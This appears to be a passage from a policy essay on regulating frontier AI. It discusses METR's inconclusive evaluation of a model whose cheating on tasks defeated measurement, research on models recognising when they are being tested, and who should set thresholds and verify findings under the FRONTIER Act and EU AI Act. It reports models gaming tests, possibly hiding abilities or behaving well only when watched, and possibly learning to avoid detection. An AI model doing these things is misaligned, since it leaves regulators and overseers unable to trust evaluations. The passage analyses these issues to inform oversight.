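METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

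If a law imposed extra safeguards on any model with a task horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring method but covered under either alternative. The company and the regulator would then argue about scoring, each knowing which method favored its side.

How testers should score cheating depends on what the test is for. Someone deciding whether to use the model for programming should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about the model breaking out of a test environment has less reason to, since finding a hidden answer may require the same skills that cause concern. A legislature should therefore have the testers choose and publish their scoring method before they see any results. It should also say what happens when the result is too uncertain to use. For instance, it could make the model subject to the safeguards until a better test is ready.

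When the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR relied on expert judgement instead. It judged from the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had supplied that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

### When models recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. It might hide a dangerous ability or behave well only while it thinks someone is watching.

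In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use, then asked each model which kind it was looking at. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of ordinary use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families they compared, the newest model scored highest.

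Li and colleagues found evidence that models can spot a test when asked directly, but this doesn't show that the models are deceptive. A model may never consider whether it is being tested unless asked, so they treat their scores as an upper limit, though they acknowledge that a model could also answer dishonestly.

A model's written answers don't reliably show whether it has noticed that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a simple detector from the internal activity of six open models, and in every model it separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that the model had noticed the test, and the detector's readings did not predict well which answers did. The detector may partly pick up differences in style, since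 the researchers compared real conversations with material such as school maths problems.

Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Under a law that depended on that assessment, there would have been no finding to act on.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which repeated earlier work on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. Testers could at least report, alongside each result, how easily models recognise the test, as Li and colleagues recommend. A regulator could then give a reassuring score less weight if the test was easy to recognise. A score showing that the model can break into networks would keep its full weight, because a model can't fake an ability it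 lacks unless it has found a way to cheat.

Measured capability is a better trigger for tightening a rule than for relaxing one. In the invented case, the failed hacking test is good evidence that the first version of the model was dangerous, but a clean result after the company adds its safeguards is weaker evidence that the danger has gone.

### Who may move a threshold

Whatever trigger a law uses, someone will eventually need to adjust it. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Under Secretary for AI Security can raise but not lower the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the thresholds should reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but a regulator who can only raise them can't extend the law to developers it doesn't already cover.

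Raising a threshold could also free some developers from independent verification. Only a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, has to hire an independent verifier. If the Under Secretary raised the spending threshold to $15 billion, a company that had spent $12 billion could dismiss its verifier, and nobody outside the company would then have a duty to warn the Secretary of an imminent catastrophic risk.

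There is a case for letting the Under Secretary loosen the law but not expand its reach. Regulators may want more power, and a small company can plan more easily if only Congress can bring it under the law. But the Under Secretary would work for a political appointee, whom large companies would be lobbying for lighter rules, and this arrangement does nothing to limit the temptation to loosen them.

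Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower its threshold, currently 10²⁵ operations, by delegated act. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that it does, which a company can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

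The EU uses a number to decide which models to look at first, and relies on evidence and judgement for the rest. This combines the triggers sensibly, because an outdated number delays scrutiny without preventing it. The drawback is that one body, the Commission, moves the threshold, judges the evidence and decides what to do.

Halac and Yared's rule suggests a middle course. A regulator could raise or lower the computing threshold by up to a factor of three each year on its own authority. A larger change would require independent testers to publish a finding that the existing threshold no longer matched the danger. If training costs fell as fast as in the earlier example, the yearly allowance would be just enough to keep up.

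### Separating the finding from the decision

A minister who wants to release a model can argue that the benefits justify the risk, or that there is no risk. The second argument is politically much safer, since nobody has to defend accepting a danger. If a separate body determines the facts, the minister can no longer choose that argument freely. Suppose the testers report that the model in the invented case still breaks into protected networks in three of 20 attempts. The minister may have the power to release it anyway, but can't claim that the safeguards work.

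Freedman's plan for accredited private testers is based on this idea. The FRONTIER Act applies it only partly, because it requires outside verifiers but has the Secretary of Commerce make both the official finding and the decision. He could disagree with the verifier about the facts and never have to weigh the risk in public. The bill could instead treat the verifier's finding as correct for 45 days unless the Secretary published evidence against it.

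One objection is that independent findings take too long. Halac and Yared's check is instant and always right, whereas METR couldn't get a firm answer about GPT-5.6 Sol. An emergency block can cover the wait, but nothing similar works for a release the company can't reverse.

The checkers' findings may also be wrong. In the example with a check costing 2.25, a typical error of about 1.3 months would cancel roughly all the benefit of the escape clause. If the checkers were biased two months towards release, they would reproduce the minister's temptation exactly, and the public would be paying for the check as well. A government can create that bias by choosing who does the checking, and a company can do so by controlling what the checkers may publish.

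METR's confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post. The same condition had applied when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says that OpenAI reviewed the post for confidential material and that no conclusions changed as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The power to block bad news gives a company some influence over the evidence even if it never uses that power, because readers can't know what it would have allowed.

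Dependence on developers' own data is harder to avoid. OpenAI supplied the model, the other test scores and the accounts of internal incidents that METR relied on. Even Li and colleagues had to assemble their examples of real use from public sources, which they say are unlikely to match any one company's traffic. A company can mislead a tester without falsifying anything, by leaving out an awkward incident.

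Judging whether the evidence has changed matters more as models improve. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared examples of GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says testers can't rule that out with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

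Unlike METR, verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have a legal right to unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. But only verifiers of very large developers would have this right, and the Under Secretary could shrink that group of developers by raising the thresholds.
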